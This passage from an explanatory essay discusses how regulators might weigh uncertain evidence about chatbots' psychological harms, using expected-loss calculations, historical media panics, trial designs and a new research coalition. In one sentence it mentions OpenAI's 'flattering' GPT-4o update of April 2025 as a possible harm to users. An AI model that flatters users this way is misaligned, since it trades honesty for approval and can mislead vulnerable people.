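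Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. His firm invests in AI companies and would benefit from fewer rules, but he is asking for the right comparison. Wren's evaluator also wants to know how much worse off people are than they would have been without Wren, and a rule based on the total number of distressed users would not account for that difference.

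Acting too early can also prevent benefits, sometimes large ones. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about 840 more crashes with injuries over the 271 million miles its driverless cars covered. If governments had kept the cars off the road until someone proved them safe, many of those crashes would presumably have happened. Similarly, a rule that stopped chatbots from discussing emotions would protect some users but leave others, who cannot afford therapy, with nobody to talk to.

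People have been wrong about new media before. In 1954, after the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, American publishers adopted a code that drove most crime and horror titles off the shelves. Decades later, a researcher who examined Wertham's papers found that he had altered and exaggerated some of his evidence.

Critics raised a different objection to the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield's warnings about digital technology and the brain. Davies (2016), in *Book Review of Susan Greenfield's 'Mind Change'*, cites their point that she did not clearly separate the effects of using technology from the effects of giving up other activities. The distinction affects the remedy. If children suffer because they have stopped playing sport, getting them to play again may help more than limiting screen time. Davies also doubts the comparison with climate change,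 because media affect people more individually than greenhouse gases do, and suggests that processed food is a better comparison.

These cases are a good reason to start with a lower estimate of how likely a new technology is to be harmful. They don't show that the next warning will be false, and some alarming claims about popular products, such as tobacco, have been true.

### An invented decision

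A calculation can show how much evidence a decision needs. Suppose Wren may be causing harm worth 10 units a year, and a safeguard that costs 1 unit a year would prevent all of it. If $p$ is the probability that the harm is real, the safeguard is worth having when

$$10p > 1$$

or when $p$ is above 10 per cent. Suppose it is 30 per cent, and a study that would settle the question takes two years. Waiting costs $2 \times 0.3 \times 10 = 6$ expected units of harm. Acting now costs 2 units. The regulator should act, even though the harm is probably not real.

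Safeguards rarely work so well. Let $H$ be the yearly harm, $c$ the yearly cost of the safeguard, $e$ the share of the harm it prevents, and $b$ the benefits it destroys each year. Acting pays when

$$p > \frac{c+b}{eH}$$

| Safeguard | Acting pays if the probability is above | Two years of acting, at 30% | Two years of waiting, at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents all the harm | 10% | 2 | 6 |
| Prevents half | 20% | 5 | 6 |
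| Prevents a quarter | 40% | 6.5 | 6 |
| Prevents all, but destroys 3 units of benefit a year | 40% | 8 | 6 |
| Prevents half and destroys 1 unit of benefit a year | 40% | 7 | 6 |

The same 30 per cent justifies acting in the first two rows and waiting in the other three. People who agree about the evidence on chatbots can therefore disagree about a rule because they have different expectations of how it would work. A hotline number costs little and takes almost nothing away from anybody, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. Banning companion chatbots for adults would need much stronger evidence.

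The decision also depends on whether anyone will remove a safeguard that proves unnecessary. Over ten years, waiting two years and then adopting the safeguard only if the harm is real has an expected loss of 8.4 units. Adopting it at once and removing it after a false alarm has an expected loss of 4.4, but never removing it raises the loss to 10. A permanent rule can therefore be worse than waiting even when a temporary one is clearly better. An expiry date written into the rule would help.

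The expected loss from testing the remedy, as Orben and Matias recommend, can be nearly as low as from adopting it. If the regulator gives the fully effective safeguard to a random half of users and this settles the question in one year, the expected loss is 2 units in the first year and 0.3 in the second. The total of 2.3 is close to the 2 units for protecting everyone, and the regulator also gets a randomised comparison.

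Even when acting on weak evidence is worthwhile overall, it can produce many false alarms. Suppose a regulator faces ten separate suspicions, each with a 15 per cent chance of being right, and adopts a fully effective safeguard against each. Together the safeguards cost 10 units a year and prevent an expected 15 units of harm, so the policy is worthwhile. But on average eight or nine of the ten safeguards will be unnecessary, and the public may stop listening to warnings before the regulator reaches the real ones.

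The probability is the weakest part of the calculation, but a panel only needs to judge whether it is above or below the threshold. If members' estimates run from 15 to 50 per cent, they can agree on the safeguard in the first row but will still disagree about the one in the third. The units are also debatable, because they put a suicide and a million small annoyances on the same scale.

### Faster ways to learn

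A *standing cohort* is a group of people whom researchers recruit before a problem appears and then question regularly. If a cohort had been answering a few questions about mood and sleep every week before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, researchers could have compared how ChatGPT users and users of other chatbots changed after the update. However, only a large cohort would reveal effects on a small number of vulnerable users.

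In participatory reporting, the public helps find problems. SPIRALS, a group of researchers at Stanford University, invites people who have had a harmful experience with a chatbot to describe it and, if they wish, donate the transcript. Such reports can arrive within days, and they are best used to decide what to ask a standing cohort about next.

A *rolling trial* deals more directly with changing products. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 regular chatbot users every month and ask a random half to give up chatbots for that month. With $n$ people in each half, the smallest effect that they have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about

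$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

standard deviations. One month's trial, with 500 people in each half, can detect an effect of about 0.18. Twelve months together can detect one of about 0.05, half the size of the effect on loneliness in the two-week trial by Zhao and colleagues. The monthly results could reveal a version that was much worse than the others, and the combined result would show the average effect of a year's versions. A moderately bad version that lasted a month could still escape notice, because eleven better months would dilute it. A rolling trial of month-long breaks also cannot measure effects that take years to develop.

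All three methods would work better with data from the companies. The Center for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns for safer technology, is asking researchers what data they need to study AI's psychological and social effects. It plans to use the answers to design open, independent infrastructure for research data.

### The AI Psychological Research Coalition

The Center for Humane Technology is also a partner in the largest recent attempt to coordinate this research. The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference on 19 and 20 October 2026 at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, reported that psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups took part. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), the organisers expected more than 75 academics from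 45 universities, and the participants agreed on seven areas that urgently need research:

- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- thinking and learning
- relationships and attachment
- identity and the regulation of emotions
- overreliance and dependency
- knowledge and information
- human development, especially in children and adolescents

They also agreed to build shared research infrastructure and to keep a literature review that they will update as new evidence arrives. Policy, legal and public health organisations promised to work with academic psychologists on ways to test safety. This could shorten the delay that Orben and Matias describe, because each team would no longer have to start from nothing. However, the list of seven areas includes no thresholds for action, so it doesn't settle what to do about any of them.

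The coalition is open about its ties to campaigners. The psychologist Zak Stein founded it with support from the university, fellow psychologist Mitch Prinstein, the Center for Humane Technology, the Human Change Foundation and Fairplay, which campaigns to protect children from technology companies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, was a partner in the conference, and one of its officers told the meeting that "we are in a public health emergency". In its literature review, the coalition describes the project as a joint effort to "bridge research and advocacy", and it plans to help research teams and policy groups with funding and publicity.

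Fairplay (2026) announced the project in February as the AI Psychological *Harms* Research Coalition. The organisers had dropped "Harms" by October, but the AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) still describes the coalition's purpose as addressing AI's psychological harms. The seven areas are broad enough for a study to find benefits, but a funder's preferences can shape a field even if no one interferes with a result. The coalition could reduce that risk by publishing every study it supports, whatever the result, and by paying some sceptics to take part.

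Urgency also affects which evidence people use. When Prinstein (2025) testified to the US Senate, he cited some preliminary data and papers that had not completed peer review, because policymakers needed guidance quickly. He told the senators this, which allowed them to take it into account. Early findings labelled this way can justify an inexpensive, reversible safeguard, but they are a poor basis for a permanent ban.

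More cautious bodies have reached similar conclusions about what to study. SmarterArticles reports that a World Health Organization workshop in January 2026 recommended treating the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, including tools not designed for mental health, and tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 American middle-school pupils and found that two to four in every classroom would rather interact with an AI than with another child. One survey cannot show whether chatbots caused that preference, but following the same pupils over time could show whether it came before or after their chatbot habit.
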